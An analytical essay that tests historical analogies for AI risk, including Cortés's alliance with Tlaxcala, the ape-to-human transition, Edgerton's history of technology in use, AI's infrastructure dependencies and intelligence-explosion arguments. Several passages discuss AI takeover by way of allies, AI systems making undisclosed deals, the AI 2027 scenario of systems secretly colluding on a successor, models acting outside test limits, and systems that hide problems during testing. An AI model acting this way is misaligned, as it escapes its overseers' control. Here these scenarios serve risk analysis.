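*Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the smallpox epidemic of 1519–20 killed 5 to 8 million people. The historian Francis Brooks called the outbreak mild, but *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) argues against him.

After readers objected that he had neglected disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests. He thinks smallpox had little to do with Cortés's victory because it also struck Cortés's allies and the defenders still put up a huge fight. He adds that Afonso won without any plague. But Afonso wanted ports, while Cortés and Pizarro set out to conquer empires, and both of them fought in places hit by an epidemic.

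Disease probably mattered more to what happened afterwards. Restall describes Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, another large Nahua city, as poised to dominate the region in August 1521, when only about a thousand Spaniards were present. Fighting went on for another 26 years, so he dates the conquest to 1517–1547. The epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million people. Acuna-Soto and colleagues think these were native fevers, carried by rodents and made worse by drought, so the Spaniards may not have brought them from Europe.

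Another part of the popular story, that the Aztecs took the invaders for gods, has a doubtful origin. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) says that one of the first people to print it, in 1552, was Cortés's chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to America.

### What the corrections leave of the lesson

These corrections rule out the idea that a few hundred men beat an empire by themselves, and they greatly weaken the claim that the conquests were fast. Even by Kokotajlo's dates, the conquest of Peru took forty years. The corrections also weaken his claim that the conquerors needed little help from home. If the conquest of Mexico lasted until 1547, the ships, settlers and officials that kept arriving from Spain were part of it.

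The lesson about allies still holds, and the corrections make it stronger. In his talk, Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you" and says each victory brings more allies for the next battle. A country or company that gives an AI system wide powers to beat a rival would be in a position like Tlaxcala's, treating a nearer enemy as the greater danger.

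*Cortes AI Risk and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay written with GPT-4's help, draws a more hopeful conclusion. Cortés attacked early because he feared another European would get there first, and he could easily have lost. AI systems that feared one another might also attack too early and have to rely on human helpers, so people might defeat the first attempt.

The historical facts in this argument are that a small group with somewhat better weapons joined a local war, and that its government later ruled most of the group's allies. The other steps are assumptions that an AI system would pursue aims its developers don't share, could bargain with people on its own behalf, and would have some counterpart to Spain, a source of reinforcements that its allies didn't control. Copies of the system could serve as reinforcements, but they would need computers, which people own and can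 switch off.

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted outside the limits of their test, which is some evidence for the first assumption. Evidence for the second would be a system making undisclosed deals with people or other systems. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuades debate champions, a skill that would help with such deals, though winning a donation is much easier than holding together an army whose soldiers can go home. If companies and governments warned one another and shut down a misbehaving system together, that would count against the comparison with conquest, because the conquerors depended on divided opponents.

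In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several other forecasters, American and Chinese AI systems gain influence by being useful in an arms race, then agree on a common successor without their governments' knowledge. This is much closer to the Spanish alliance with Tlaxcala than to a conquest by a few heroes with guns. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares people facing superintelligence with Aztecs who could not have imagined a gun. The comparison is a fair illustration of an unforeseeable weapon, but guns are a poor explanation of why Tenochtitlan fell.

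### From ape to human

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps six or seven million years ago. The human brain has largely the same structure as a chimpanzee's but a little over three times the volume, about 1,350 cubic centimetres compared with about 400. There are now more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what people decide.

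Vinge compared the gap between machines and people to the gap between people and animals to suggest how large the change would be. In a debate with Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog in late 2008, Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that the change could be sudden. In one post he imagined two observers who had never seen intelligence, a Believer and a Skeptic, arguing about whether the new animals with language would achieve much. The Skeptic wrongly predicts that they won't, despite reasoning sensibly from everything that has happened on Earth so far.

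Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in more detail in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Evolving a human brain from an ape's did not take exponentially more natural selection, yet it brought an enormous gain in ability. So, at least in that range, each further improvement in a mind was not vastly harder to achieve than the one before. If the same holds for machines, a modest advance in design could open a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. The improved machine could also work on its own design, whereas early humans could not redesign their own brains.

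The timing of human history is evidence against the assumption that humans' bigger brains directly produced their present power. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. For about 96 percent of the species' existence, then, people lived entirely by hunting and gathering, the slowest growth mode in Hanson's economic record. On this evidence, a brain like ours was not enough to transform the world quickly.

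### Hanson's and Christiano's replies

Hanson replied in 2008 that a better brain could not pass from early humans to chimpanzees, because the two could not interbreed, so it spread only as humans did. But useful inventions also spread among people through imitation, conversation and trade, and the first group to have one seldom keeps the whole benefit. He expected AI improvements to spread in the same way, with many systems and firms trading and copying one another, unless something prevented it. He also thought that most of humanity's power comes from know-how accumulated over thousands of years, and rather little from the basic design of the mind.

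However, technology takes time to leak, and the conquests show that the delay can matter. Dyck cites cases in which the Incas captured Spanish horses and made captive Spaniards produce gunpowder. Technology was leaking, as Hanson would expect, but the Incas still lost. A developer whose system improved faster than rivals could copy it might keep its lead in the same way. Yudkowsky's fear depends more on whether improvement outpaces copying than on brain size.

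The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, and the ability to make tools or do science was almost irrelevant to that, so it is unsurprising that a few simple changes made an ape far better at technology. AI companies, by contrast, are already trying hard to build systems that do valuable work, and they will probably find the easy improvements early. Somebody will build a system that is mediocre at improving AI before anybody builds one that is excellent at it.

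Christiano's view led him to expect that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Growth would still be extremely fast, but people would see it coming.

The weak point of his reply is the assumption that developers know which abilities will matter. Training a model to predict text also taught it to translate and to write programs, which early developers had not directly aimed at. An important ability could still appear suddenly if nobody was measuring it. The three accounts predict different things about AI:

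| | What gave humans their power | What to expect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A better design of brain | A modest change in design brings a jump in many abilities at once |
| Hanson | Know-how that people accumulated, copied and traded | Leaders stay only a little ahead, and gains spread across many firms |
| Christiano | Abilities that evolution had hardly selected for until then | Steady progress on whatever developers aim at |

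### Experiments on copying

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and causes. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children succeeded about three-quarters of the time and the apes about a third.

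In 2012, Lewis Dean and his colleagues tested whether groups could build on what their members had learned. They used a puzzle box with three stages, each of which could be solved only after the one before. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it, after 30 hours with the box. The children showed each other what to do, copied one another and shared the stickers they had won.

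These results support Hanson in part. The main difference at the age of two is in learning from others, which lets knowledge accumulate over generations, a process researchers call cumulative culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the same point with European explorers who were as intelligent as anyone else but starved in places where local people lived well, because they lacked local knowledge. When Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861, they ate a local fern without preparing it as the Aboriginal people did, and died. Their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha people and survived.

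But the ability to copy is a property of the brain, so Yudkowsky could reply that a small change in its design made the rest possible. Humans and chimpanzees also differ less sharply in this ability than it once seemed. In a 2024 study in Zambia, none of 66 chimpanzees worked out in three months how to get peanuts from a box, but 14 learned how after the researchers trained one animal in each group. Chimpanzees can therefore copy something they fail to invent, but they don't seem to build on earlier inventions as people do.

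A language model is trained on much of humanity's written knowledge, so it starts with the culture that humans took hundreds of thousands of years to build. If accumulated culture explains most of human power, machines may already have made that jump, with no second one to come. But a company can copy everything a model has learned onto thousands of machines at once, whereas a person's skills die with them. If AI systems began adding to a common store of discoveries without people's help, their culture could grow far faster than ours did, and Hanson's account would also predict rapid change.

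Yudkowsky and Christiano compared forecasts on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores, with five of six problems solved. The result is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had given it at least twice the probability Christiano did. Progress had also been visible the year before, when a DeepMind system missed gold by one point.

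### Evolution as a lesson about goals

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book also uses evolution to argue about what machines will want. Natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. They argue that training a machine to please its users may likewise produce one that wants a strange substitute. The history is sound, but AI developers can examine a system, test it in unusual situations and retrain it, whereas evolution could not look ahead. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that behaves well only during testing, because further training might teach it to hide the problem.

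In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, offered a more hopeful analogy from biology. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. But a baby has this control only because evolution favoured mothers who cared for the children carrying their genes. Nothing comparable makes a machine care about its makers' welfare, so developers would have to train it to care and find a way to check that they had succeeded.

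## What the comparisons leave out about infrastructure and older technology

People who compare AI with conquest or human evolution focus on a clever mind or a small band of soldiers and say much less about what supported them. Cortés depended on Tlaxcalan food and Spanish ships, and Gutenberg's successors depended on paper mills, credit and the Frankfurt fairs. Historians and sociologists of technology argue that people who tell history as a series of inventions leave out the infrastructure a new technology needs and the older technologies that stay in use beside it. If they are right, many of the usual comparisons start from a false picture of the past event.

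### Edgerton's history of things in use

The British historian David Edgerton made the best-known case in *The Shock of the Old* (2006), a history of technology since 1900. He had developed the argument earlier in ten theses, first published in French. In the Spanish version, *De la innovación al uso* (2002), he complains that historians study innovation and present the result as a history of technology, although the two involve different dates, places and people.

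Histories place the steam engine around 1800, but it mattered more in 1900, even in England. British coal consumption didn't peak until the 1950s. The aeroplane was an American invention, but Europeans did more to develop it before 1914. Women received only 1.4 percent of American patents in a sample of years between 1905 and 1921, so a history of inventors leaves out most of the people who used sewing machines and stoves.

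Edgerton's most striking examples come from war. In strategy+business' *Technology and Its Discontents*, he points out that Hitler's army invaded Russia with more horses than Napoleon's had 130 years earlier. The historian of science Steven Shapin, in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, adds that a single American division in Italy used more than ten thousand horses and mules. Edgerton also estimates that Germany spent $500 million on the V-2 rocket, and that all the V-2s together did less damage than one British air raid on a city could. The money spent on the atomic bomb could have bought thousands more B-29 bombers or five times as much artillery.

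The horses are good evidence that old and new technologies overlap for a long time, but they are a poor guide to which one is replacing the other. Germany relied on horses partly because it was short of lorries and fuel, and armies gave up most of their horses within a few years after the war. Comparing the bomb with B-29s measures only the bomb's contribution to the Allied victory. Governments have also used nuclear weapons to deter one another for eighty years, though nobody has detonated one in war since 1945.

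Edgerton's more important rule is that a technology's importance depends on the alternatives, not on how many people use it. Offices everywhere use staplers, but nobody thinks bureaucracy would collapse without them. The economist Robert Fogel estimated that the United States would have lost a few percent of its national output in 1890 without railways, because other transport could have carried much of the freight. Edgerton once asked engineering students for an alternative to satellites in long-distance communication. They couldn't name one, although companies were laying fibre-optic cable around the world at the time.

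By this rule, ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users are weak evidence of its importance. Someone who asks it for a recipe could have found one in a book or through a search engine. But a system that designed a drug no human team would have found could matter enormously with only a handful of users. The rule therefore weakens some evidence for rapid change, and it also gives reason to doubt that low use means small effects.

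Edgerton does not deny that technology changes fast. He told strategy+business that there are "very, very many new things under the sun" and that he objects to "pseudo-change" and the worship of future change. A review in the London Review of Books describes his book as a call to study how old and new technologies interact, not an attack on innovation.

He was much harsher about AI. In December 2017 he told a House of Lords committee that talk of a fourth industrial revolution was "reheated rhetoric", as Computer Weekly reported in *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee*. He read out part of a 1963 speech by Harold Wilson, soon to be prime minister, and said it could be used word for word in 2017. He also warned against telling people that their children must learn AI techniques for a future that might never happen, and thought Brexit would matter far more to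 their job prospects. The similarity of the speeches shows that politicians repeat themselves, but not that the technology of 2017 resembled that of 1963, and five years after he spoke ChatGPT was in many classrooms.

### Systems and the parts nobody notices

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes describes how electricity became infrastructure in the United States, Germany and Britain from 1880 to 1930. He divides the process into four stages: invention and development, transfer to new places, growth, and momentum. A system has momentum once so many people, machines and investments depend on it that its direction is hard to change.

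Hughes showed that Thomas Edison designed a whole system and fitted the light bulb to it. Edison wanted to compete with gas on price, but the copper needed for the mains could have made electric light too expensive. He used a high-resistance filament partly to save copper. A lamp's power is its voltage multiplied by its current, so a bulb with high resistance could give the same light at a higher voltage and a lower current. Halving the current cuts the heat lost in a given wire to a quarter, which allowed Edison to use much thinner wires.

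Hughes used the military term "reverse salient", a place where an advancing front lags behind, for a component that holds back the rest of a system. Edison's direct current could travel only about a mile economically, so engineers worked on that problem until alternating current solved it. Politics could also hold a system back. Before the First World War, London had about 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies, while one company supplied most of Chicago, although both cities had the same inventions. Edgerton credits Hughes with paying more attention to how technology was used than most historians do, but objects that even Hughes mainly describes how the systems evolved and stops in 1930.

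The American sociologist Susan Leigh Star explained that people stop noticing infrastructure while it works and notice it again when it breaks. *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020) lists this among the nine properties she gave infrastructure in 1999. Infrastructure also sits inside other structures, follows standards so that it can connect to other systems, and grows in pieces. It builds on an "installed base", the equipment and habits already in place, and inherits the base's strengths and limits. For example, American companies laid many of their optical fibres along old railway lines.

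What counts as infrastructure also depends on who is using it. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argue that something becomes infrastructure in practice, for particular people doing particular work, rather than being a fixed layer, such as railway tracks, on which other things run. A cook takes the water supply for granted, while a plumber works on it. Histories of invention are mostly about people who, like the cook, could take their supplies for granted.

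On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web, made ChatGPT unavailable to many users for several hours. Few of them had any reason to know that ChatGPT depended on Cloudflare. The outage shows that a component is necessary, but not that it sets the pace of change. Factories also needed water to run, but the water supply had little effect on how long they took to adopt electric motors.

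### Rupture talk

Enthusiasts also present new technologies as a break with everything before them. The historian Gabrielle Hecht named this habit "rupture talk" in her work on France, which rebuilt its national confidence around nuclear technology in the 1950s. *Uranium production in Africa* describes a related belief that Hecht calls nuclear exceptionalism. Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons both treated them as unlike anything else people had made, and claimed that splitting the atom had split history too. Yet most of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from a mine in the Belgian Congo, which colonial rulers and African miners had opened for radium decades earlier.

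Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, applies Hecht's idea to his own field in *We Have Never Been Digital*. In 1953, before any American company had used a computer for administration, a business systems specialist named W. B. Worthington predicted that computers would bring changes similar to those of printing but "far beyond" them. Worthington, who soon left his job to become a consultant on the electronic future, warned that few businesses could risk giving a rival a five-year lead. Hundreds rushed to buy computers that cost more to run and did less than expected.

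Haigh finds two later waves of the same enthusiasm, around the microcomputer and the internet. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, head of MIT's Media Lab, correctly predicted that phones would screen calls, but his prediction that cuff links would communicate with each other by satellite did not come true. He was on the board of Motorola, which was investing billions of dollars in a satellite network that failed soon after its launch in 1998.

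According to Haigh, rupture talk is useful to enthusiasts because it lets them dismiss history in advance. They can tell anyone who suggests that the change might be slow or uneven that the old rules no longer apply. But Worthington did use history, citing printing to show how large the change would be while ignoring how long printing took. Some people do the same with AI, calling it bigger than the Industrial Revolution but rejecting the Industrial Revolution's timetable.

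Haigh also borrows an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who made repairs at home with a 35-year-old electric drill and a hammer, a type of tool hundreds of thousands of years old. Everyday life mixes technologies of different ages in this way, and people stop thinking of a technology as the future once it becomes familiar.

Haigh's examples don't prove that the next prediction is false. Worthington was wrong about the 1950s, but computers did eventually take over most office administration. According to the summary of Haigh's 2025 column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, calling language models "artificial intelligence" leads customers to expect abilities the models lack. That describes sales well, but models have gained many abilities since, so the gap between what the name implies and what the models can do has to be measured again each year.

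### How to make a clean break

A storyteller can turn gradual change into a sudden revolution without stating anything false. Electric light shows how:

1. Choose a famous invention and date it by its first success. Edison's bulb gives 1879.
2. Leave out what already existed. The steam engines that drove Edison's generators, the coal that fired them and the bankers who paid for them have no date in the story, because nobody invented them that year.
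3. Leave out whatever went on alongside the new technology or slowly declined. Edgerton notes that English has words for invention and adoption but no special word for use, or for its decline.
4. Credit the invention with later effects. The productivity gains of the 1920s become part of what happened in 1879.
5. Compare a year well before the invention with one long after it, such as 1870 with 1930.

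Between 1870 and 1930, most people used the same lamps and tools each year as the year before. But daily life changed so much over the whole period that 1879, when Edison demonstrated his light bulb, looks like a sharp break in hindsight.

The same steps would work for ChatGPT, with 30 November 2022 as the date. The story would leave out the graphics chips Nvidia had developed for video games and the web pages people had been writing since the 1990s. It would also leave out the roughly 49,000 online workers who, around 2010, sorted millions of photographs into categories for ImageNet, the collection later used to train AlexNet, which demonstrated the value of neural networks.

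### What one AI model depends on

Developers publish little about their newest models, so an older one better shows what these models depend on. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with an unusually detailed report. The company trained it on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a total of roughly 31 million chip-hours. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could have used about 22 gigawatt-hours, about what 2,000 American homes use in a year.

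Breakdowns made the infrastructure visible, as Star would expect. Over 54 days of training, Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, most caused by faulty hardware. Thousands of chips sometimes started or stopped at once, which changed the data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts and strained the grid. Training also ran 1 or 2 percent slower in the heat of the day.

Each part of the model's supply chain builds on something older:

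| What the model needs | Where it comes from | Older technology or institution behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | TSMC's factories in Taiwan, using Dutch lithography machines | Optics from the German firm Zeiss, founded in 1846 |
| Memory | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Ordinary computer memory, which competes for the same factories |
| Electricity | Regional grids | Coal, gas and nuclear power stations |
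| Connections | Fibre and undersea cables | Railway and telegraph routes |
| Text | Web pages, books and computer code | Writing, printing and volunteer projects such as Wikipedia |
| Legal permission | Courts, licences and planning authorities | Copyright law, which dates from 1710 in Britain |

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and each costs around $200 million. Manufacturers melt the silicon for chips in crucibles lined with very pure quartz, much of which comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, its mines stopped work, and chipmakers around the world had to consider their reliance on them.

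Memory was in short supply by 2026. AI chips use stacks of fast memory that take about three times as much factory capacity to make as the same amount of ordinary memory. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already taken all its output for 2026. In December, Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers for schools and hobbyists, raised its prices that month and again in February 2026, blaming the cost of memory.

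The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total, and that their use had been growing by 12 percent a year. At that pace they would have used about 465 terawatt-hours in 2025, slightly more than France. AI accounts for only part of this use. Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some places, such as Ireland, where they used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024.

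PJM, which runs the grid for 13 American states and Washington, DC, tries to buy enough capacity in advance to keep a safe reserve. Its auction in December 2025, for the year beginning in June 2027, fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of that target. In January 2026 the White House and several governors pressed PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power stations. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from a Three Mile Island reactor that first ran in 1974 and that its owner is restarting. In Hughes's terms, power has become the reverse salient of AI, and companies are dealing with the shortage partly by bringing old equipment back into use.

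Llama's training text contained about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At 100,000 tokens a book, that is equivalent to 156 million books, more than the 130 million titles that Google once estimated had ever been published. Almost all the people who wrote the text did so for other reasons and without being asked.

Some people work for AI companies directly. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text to help OpenAI teach its systems to detect it. Developers now also hire lawyers, doctors and programmers to write and grade answers to difficult questions.

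The law on using text to train models is still partly unsettled. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

These dependencies mostly affect the companies that build AI, because most of their customers already have the phones and internet connections they need. The comparison with electrification therefore fits AI's producers better than its users, and shortages are likely to appear first as usage limits and higher prices.

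### Whether the singularity was the Industrial Revolution

If a revolution always grows out of older systems, the singularity might already have happened. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that it was the Industrial Revolution and was over by the end of 1918. He called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but it became influential.

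Shalizi lists the features people expect of a singularity and finds each one in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially but unpredictably. Human life changed massively, old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people became closely bound up with machines. Markets and bureaucracies, which are vast, inhuman systems for processing information, spread over the world. They calculate constantly and tend to expand, although they have no intentions and no intelligence as people experience it.

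The match is good for two of the three meanings of "singularity", since growth did speed up enormously and clever people misjudged it. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons feared that expensive coal would end Britain's rise, and gave little weight to oil. But Shalizi's list doesn't include Good's machine that designs better machines, which Vinge considered essential, so an intelligence explosion could still lie ahead even if everything on the list had happened by 1918. The 1918 end date is also doubtful, because world income per person grew faster between 1950 and 1973 than at any time in the nineteenth century.

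The political scientist Henry Farrell drops that date in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. He describes a "Slow Singularity" that is still under way, with mechanised work, electrification, computers and AI as successive stages. Each took a long time because it required new kinds of organisation, and people fought over who would benefit. Without an end date, the theory is more plausible but harder to refute, because almost any future change could count as the next stage.

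By 2026 Farrell and Shalizi had turned the argument into a research programme. They build on the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who thought that each person can process only a little information, so people rely on arrangements that process it for them. A buyer in a market needs to know the price of copper but not why it has risen. An official uses census categories instead of knowing every citizen. Farrell and Shalizi see language models as another such arrangement, which summarises a huge body of writing.

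Every summary discards information, and what it discards can favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting each load. Elevator owners then mixed poor grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a higher grade. Farmers believed they were being cheated but found it hard to fight a system that looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi want researchers to ask the same kinds of questions about AI, such as whose situations a model summarises badly and who profits from that.

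They use the approach to criticise the idea that AI could replace civil servants and carry out a leader's orders exactly. Officials constantly choose between aims that can't be measured on the same scale. In the 1930s the American public works agency had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and no calculation can settle how much of one aim is worth how much of the other. Subordinates also learn to manipulate whatever their superiors measure. Chinese provincial officials, judged on economic growth, adjusted their growth figures, and officials judged by an AI summary could adjust the documents it reads.

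Rupture talk can affect such decisions before the technology arrives. Either Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to Elon Musk's US government cost-cutting team whether dismissing many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would come in 2026 and the government would not need the experts.

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies shows that a system can do great harm without wanting anything. It is less convincing as Farrell and Shalizi's reason for setting aside worries about independent AI agents. Markets and bureaucracies consist of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. As companies replace these people with AI agents, they also remove these ways of resisting the system.

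### Whether dependence makes change slow

Existing infrastructure can also speed the spread of a technology that depends on it. Star said that a new system inherits the strengths of the installed base as well as its limits. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis in 122 days. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines. The wartime United States also built its uranium and plutonium plants within a few years. But such speed is easier for one company than for an industry, because if every company orders turbines at once, the factories that make them will be booked for years.

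Old parts can also produce a sharp change when somebody combines them in a new way. In April 1956 the American haulier Malcom McLean loaded 58 steel boxes onto a converted wartime tanker in Newark. Cranes, lorries, ships and boxes were all familiar. Loading loose cargo cost nearly $6 a ton, and McLean's company calculated that loading the boxes cost about 16 cents a ton. The history of each part would not have been enough to predict that figure. However, containers changed world trade only after shipping lines agreed on standard sizes and ports rebuilt their docks, which took another decade or two.

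Historians who look for continuity can also distort events, because every invention comes from earlier parts and someone who lists only those parts will never find a break. Such lists are evidence about what could stop or delay a technology, but historians have to measure its effects separately.

### Whether machines that do research have a precedent

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept all this history and still reply that no earlier technology did research. Steam engines and computers are partial precedents. Early steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel, and engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades, but people did the inventing in both cases. Unlike general claims that a new technology breaks with the past, this one is about a specific property, so researchers can check whether AI has it.

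Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research suggests that AI is acquiring the property. It doesn't yet show that research is running away. Thorstad uses a rule from computing that an overall process can't go faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work took no time at all, the whole would still be only ten times faster. Applied to Anthropic's figure, and assuming that the 26 percent takes 26 percent of the time, the most it could gain is

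1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

or about 35 percent more speed, even if Claude finished its share instantly. Claude's share of the work also still needed human supervision. At 90 percent, the limit would be Thorstad's factor of ten.

Thorstad's other main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He discusses a formula from Nick Bostrom in which the speed of improvement equals design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. That difficulty has risen in chip research. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over about 21 doublings of chip capacity, so each doubling took on average about 15 percent more effort than the one before.

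But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose machines running on the chips did all the research, so that effort doubled each time the chips did, while difficulty rose only 15 percent. Each doubling would take about 57 percent as long as the last, or 24 months, then 14, then 8, and the formula would reach infinity in under five years. Rising difficulty therefore doesn't prevent an explosion unless it rises at least as fast as effort.

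The five-year result is absurd because it ignores the factories. A better chip design is of little use until someone has built a plant to make it, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies to every stage of that work, from mining to power supply. He also points to physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. His argument about bottlenecks is therefore a stronger case against an explosion than his argument about the difficulty of finding new ideas.

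Thorstad adds that computing power has grown exponentially while performance, such as chess ratings, has improved only linearly. But whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in those odds. Nobody knows which scale would best describe the ability to do research.

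Even if Thorstad is right, machines somewhat better than most professionals could transform the economy without meeting his definition of a singularity. He disputes the claim that machines will surpass people by several orders of magnitude, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

Thorstad's objection to extrapolating from a single moment also applies to the laboratories' figures. The philosopher David Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion by noting how much Alan Turing's slightly greater ability achieved in the early days of computing. Thorstad replies that this is one point on a curve, taken when the easy discoveries were still available. Anthropic's six months of data are not much more than that, and its agents had plenty of routine programming to take over first. The weak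 judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in AI agents suggests that the remaining work will be harder to take over.

The remaining work includes training runs and experiments, which take time however clever the researcher is. If they take up half of a project's time, automating everything else can at most double its speed. More chips would shorten the runs and experiments, but the supply of chips depends on the plants and power stations described above. Better methods that need fewer chips would avoid that limit, so an intelligence explosion could move faster than its infrastructure grows. Published estimates of how quickly such methods become harder to find differ on whether progress would speed up or slow down.
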